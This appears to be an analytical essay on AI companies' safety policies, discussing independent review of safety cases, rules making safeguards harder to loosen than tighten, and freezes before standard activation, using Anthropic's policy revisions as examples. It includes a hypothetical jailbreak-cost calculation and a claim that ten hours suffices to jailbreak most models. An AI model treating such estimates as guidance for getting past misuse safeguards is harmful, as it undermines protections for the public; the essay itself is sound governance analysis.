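A floor built from current practice can stop companies from weakening their safeguards, but it contains only what somebody has already done. Developers need some other reason to build new safeguards. Karnofsky has noticed that lawmakers find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow, and he hopes the floor will rise as companies adopt more measures that "don't slow them down". Security against state attackers would slow them down a great deal, so it is the protection least likely to be added to the floor this way.

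### A safety case that somebody else judges

The standard for safeguards can stay flexible without the developer judging its own safeguards if the developer argues that they are sufficient and an outsider decides whether the argument succeeds. Karnofsky would recommend something like this to governments. He says it is inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company argue for its drug and then decides whether the company may sell it. AI developers would have to cover certain topics but could choose how to show that the risk was low.

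In a hypothetical safety case for misuse safeguards, an attacker needs a model's help for 60 days. Each jailbreak takes 50 hours of skilled work to find and lasts five days before the developer fixes it, so the attacker needs 12 jailbreaks and 600 hours of work. The developer states in advance that its case fails if the total drops below 300 hours. A reviewer can then test each figure, for example by hiring people to look for jailbreaks or by timing the fixes.

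The benefit appears when the facts change. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* believed that about ten hours of effort would jailbreak practically any model, though he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. With his figure, the attacker needs 120 hours and the case fails under the same standard. A developer that had promised only to run classifiers would still be keeping its promise.

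Much depends on the reviewer's independence and powers. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must choose reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and whose income does not depend entirely on developers like it. It sends them the risk report within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to comment publicly on the report's reasoning and redactions within 30 days. Anthropic has to seek this review only when a model has passed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then, and the reviewers cannot stop a release, though their comments can embarrass the company.

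Suitable reviewers are also scarce. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified for the job. He expects government agencies to be unwilling to comment publicly on individual companies. He regards outside review as high-stakes and experimental, because an unreasonable reviewer could do damage and the company would struggle to respond without revealing secrets.

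METR is an obvious candidate to prescribe safeguards, but it now seems more interested in examining the ones companies have. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, someone from METR described its purpose as giving the world an independent source of knowledge about how dangerous AI systems are, partly by attacking companies' protections to find what the companies had missed. The same person acknowledged that METR might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments. METR still publishes example frameworks, but it calls them illustrative and says they are not recommendations.

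### Making it harder to loosen a standard than to tighten it

Karnofsky wants to make it hard to change good policies for bad reasons without making every change hard. In the weeks before a release, a company's board may not be able to tell a good reason from a bad one, but it can usually tell whether a change adds or removes protection. A developer could therefore let its chief executive tighten a standard alone, but require the consent of the board and an independent body to loosen it.

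In 2023, METR proposed a different obstacle to loosening safeguards, in a passage that Karnofsky's post quotes. A company could continue despite missing safeguards because careless rivals were pressing ahead, but it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was too strong. A company in the grey zone cannot truthfully say that the danger is immediate, and he expects that nobody would be alarmed if one invoked such a clause today.

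There is some evidence that a mild obstacle to changing safeguards works. Karnofsky has often heard colleagues at Anthropic point out that they would have to explain any change to how the classifiers work in the next update to the safeguards report. He thinks this requirement discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't prohibit them.

Making safety standards harder to lower can lead companies to set lower ones at the start. Karnofsky writes that if he had known how badly people would take later revisions, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version. Other developers can draw the same lesson, because if a company can raise its standard freely but can't easily lower it, its safest course is to start low and stay there.

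Someone also has to decide which changes count as loosening. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy made some safeguards stricter and others looser in a single document. A company could hide a loosening among improvements unless its board voted on each change separately. Replacing one control with another is even harder to classify, and a cautious rule would count it as loosening until an outsider agreed that the new control protected as well as the old one.

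### A freeze before activation

A developer could also promise not to loosen a standard shortly before a model needs it. For example, if Anthropic had been under a 90-day freeze (an arbitrary length) when it activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, the freeze would have begun on 21 February.

| Amendment | Days before activation | What Anthropic loosened | Effect of the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, 15 October 2024 | 219 | Several safeguards, including protection against states | None |
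| Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | 52 | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Blocked only if the freeze covers the whole policy |
| Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | 8 | Protection against employees with access to the weights | Blocked |

Both 2025 amendments fall within the period, but a freeze on safeguards alone would have blocked only the second. The first, version 2.1, added a capability threshold, which a well-drafted freeze should allow. The freeze would not have covered version 2.0, the largest rewrite, unless it had lasted more than seven months.

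A company does not know in advance when it will activate a standard, so it could not tell when the 90 days before activation had begun. The rule would be easier to apply if any loosening took effect 90 days after publication, and a model that needed the standard sooner had to meet the old text. The amendment of 14 May would then have taken effect on 12 August, and Claude Opus 4 would have spent its first 82 days on the market under the old footnote about insiders.

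If the old footnote was a mistake, as Anthropic believed, keeping it would have forced the company to delay the release, adopt burdensome temporary measures, or break its policy. Suppose that at the invented company, where 400 employees can get access to the weights, having a colleague check their commands, as the old standard required, took each of them an extra hour a day. Over the 58 working days in that period, this comes to 23,200 hours, or about 13 years of one person's work. If the checks added almost nothing to safety, most of that time would have been wasted, and some of it might have gone into better classifiers.

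The loss would at least have ended on 12 August. If the old footnote was right, loosening it exposed the weights to 400 people, and nobody can undo a theft. This favours a short freeze for security standards. The case for freezing deployment standards is less clear, because a developer can usually withdraw a model or repair a filter.

A freeze could do harm if the old text required something dangerous, such as a control with a newly discovered flaw. It would therefore need an exception, and someone outside the company would have to decide when the exception applied, because a company that could exempt itself would be in the same position as Anthropic on 14 May.

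The rule also does nothing where no standard exists. OpenAI had not written its Critical safeguards when it began to suspect that Astra needed them, so it had no text to freeze. Anthropic replaced its plans for ASL-4 in February 2026 without activating that level. A freeze might encourage more companies to do the same, since a company could avoid being held to an old standard by abandoning it before the freeze takes effect.
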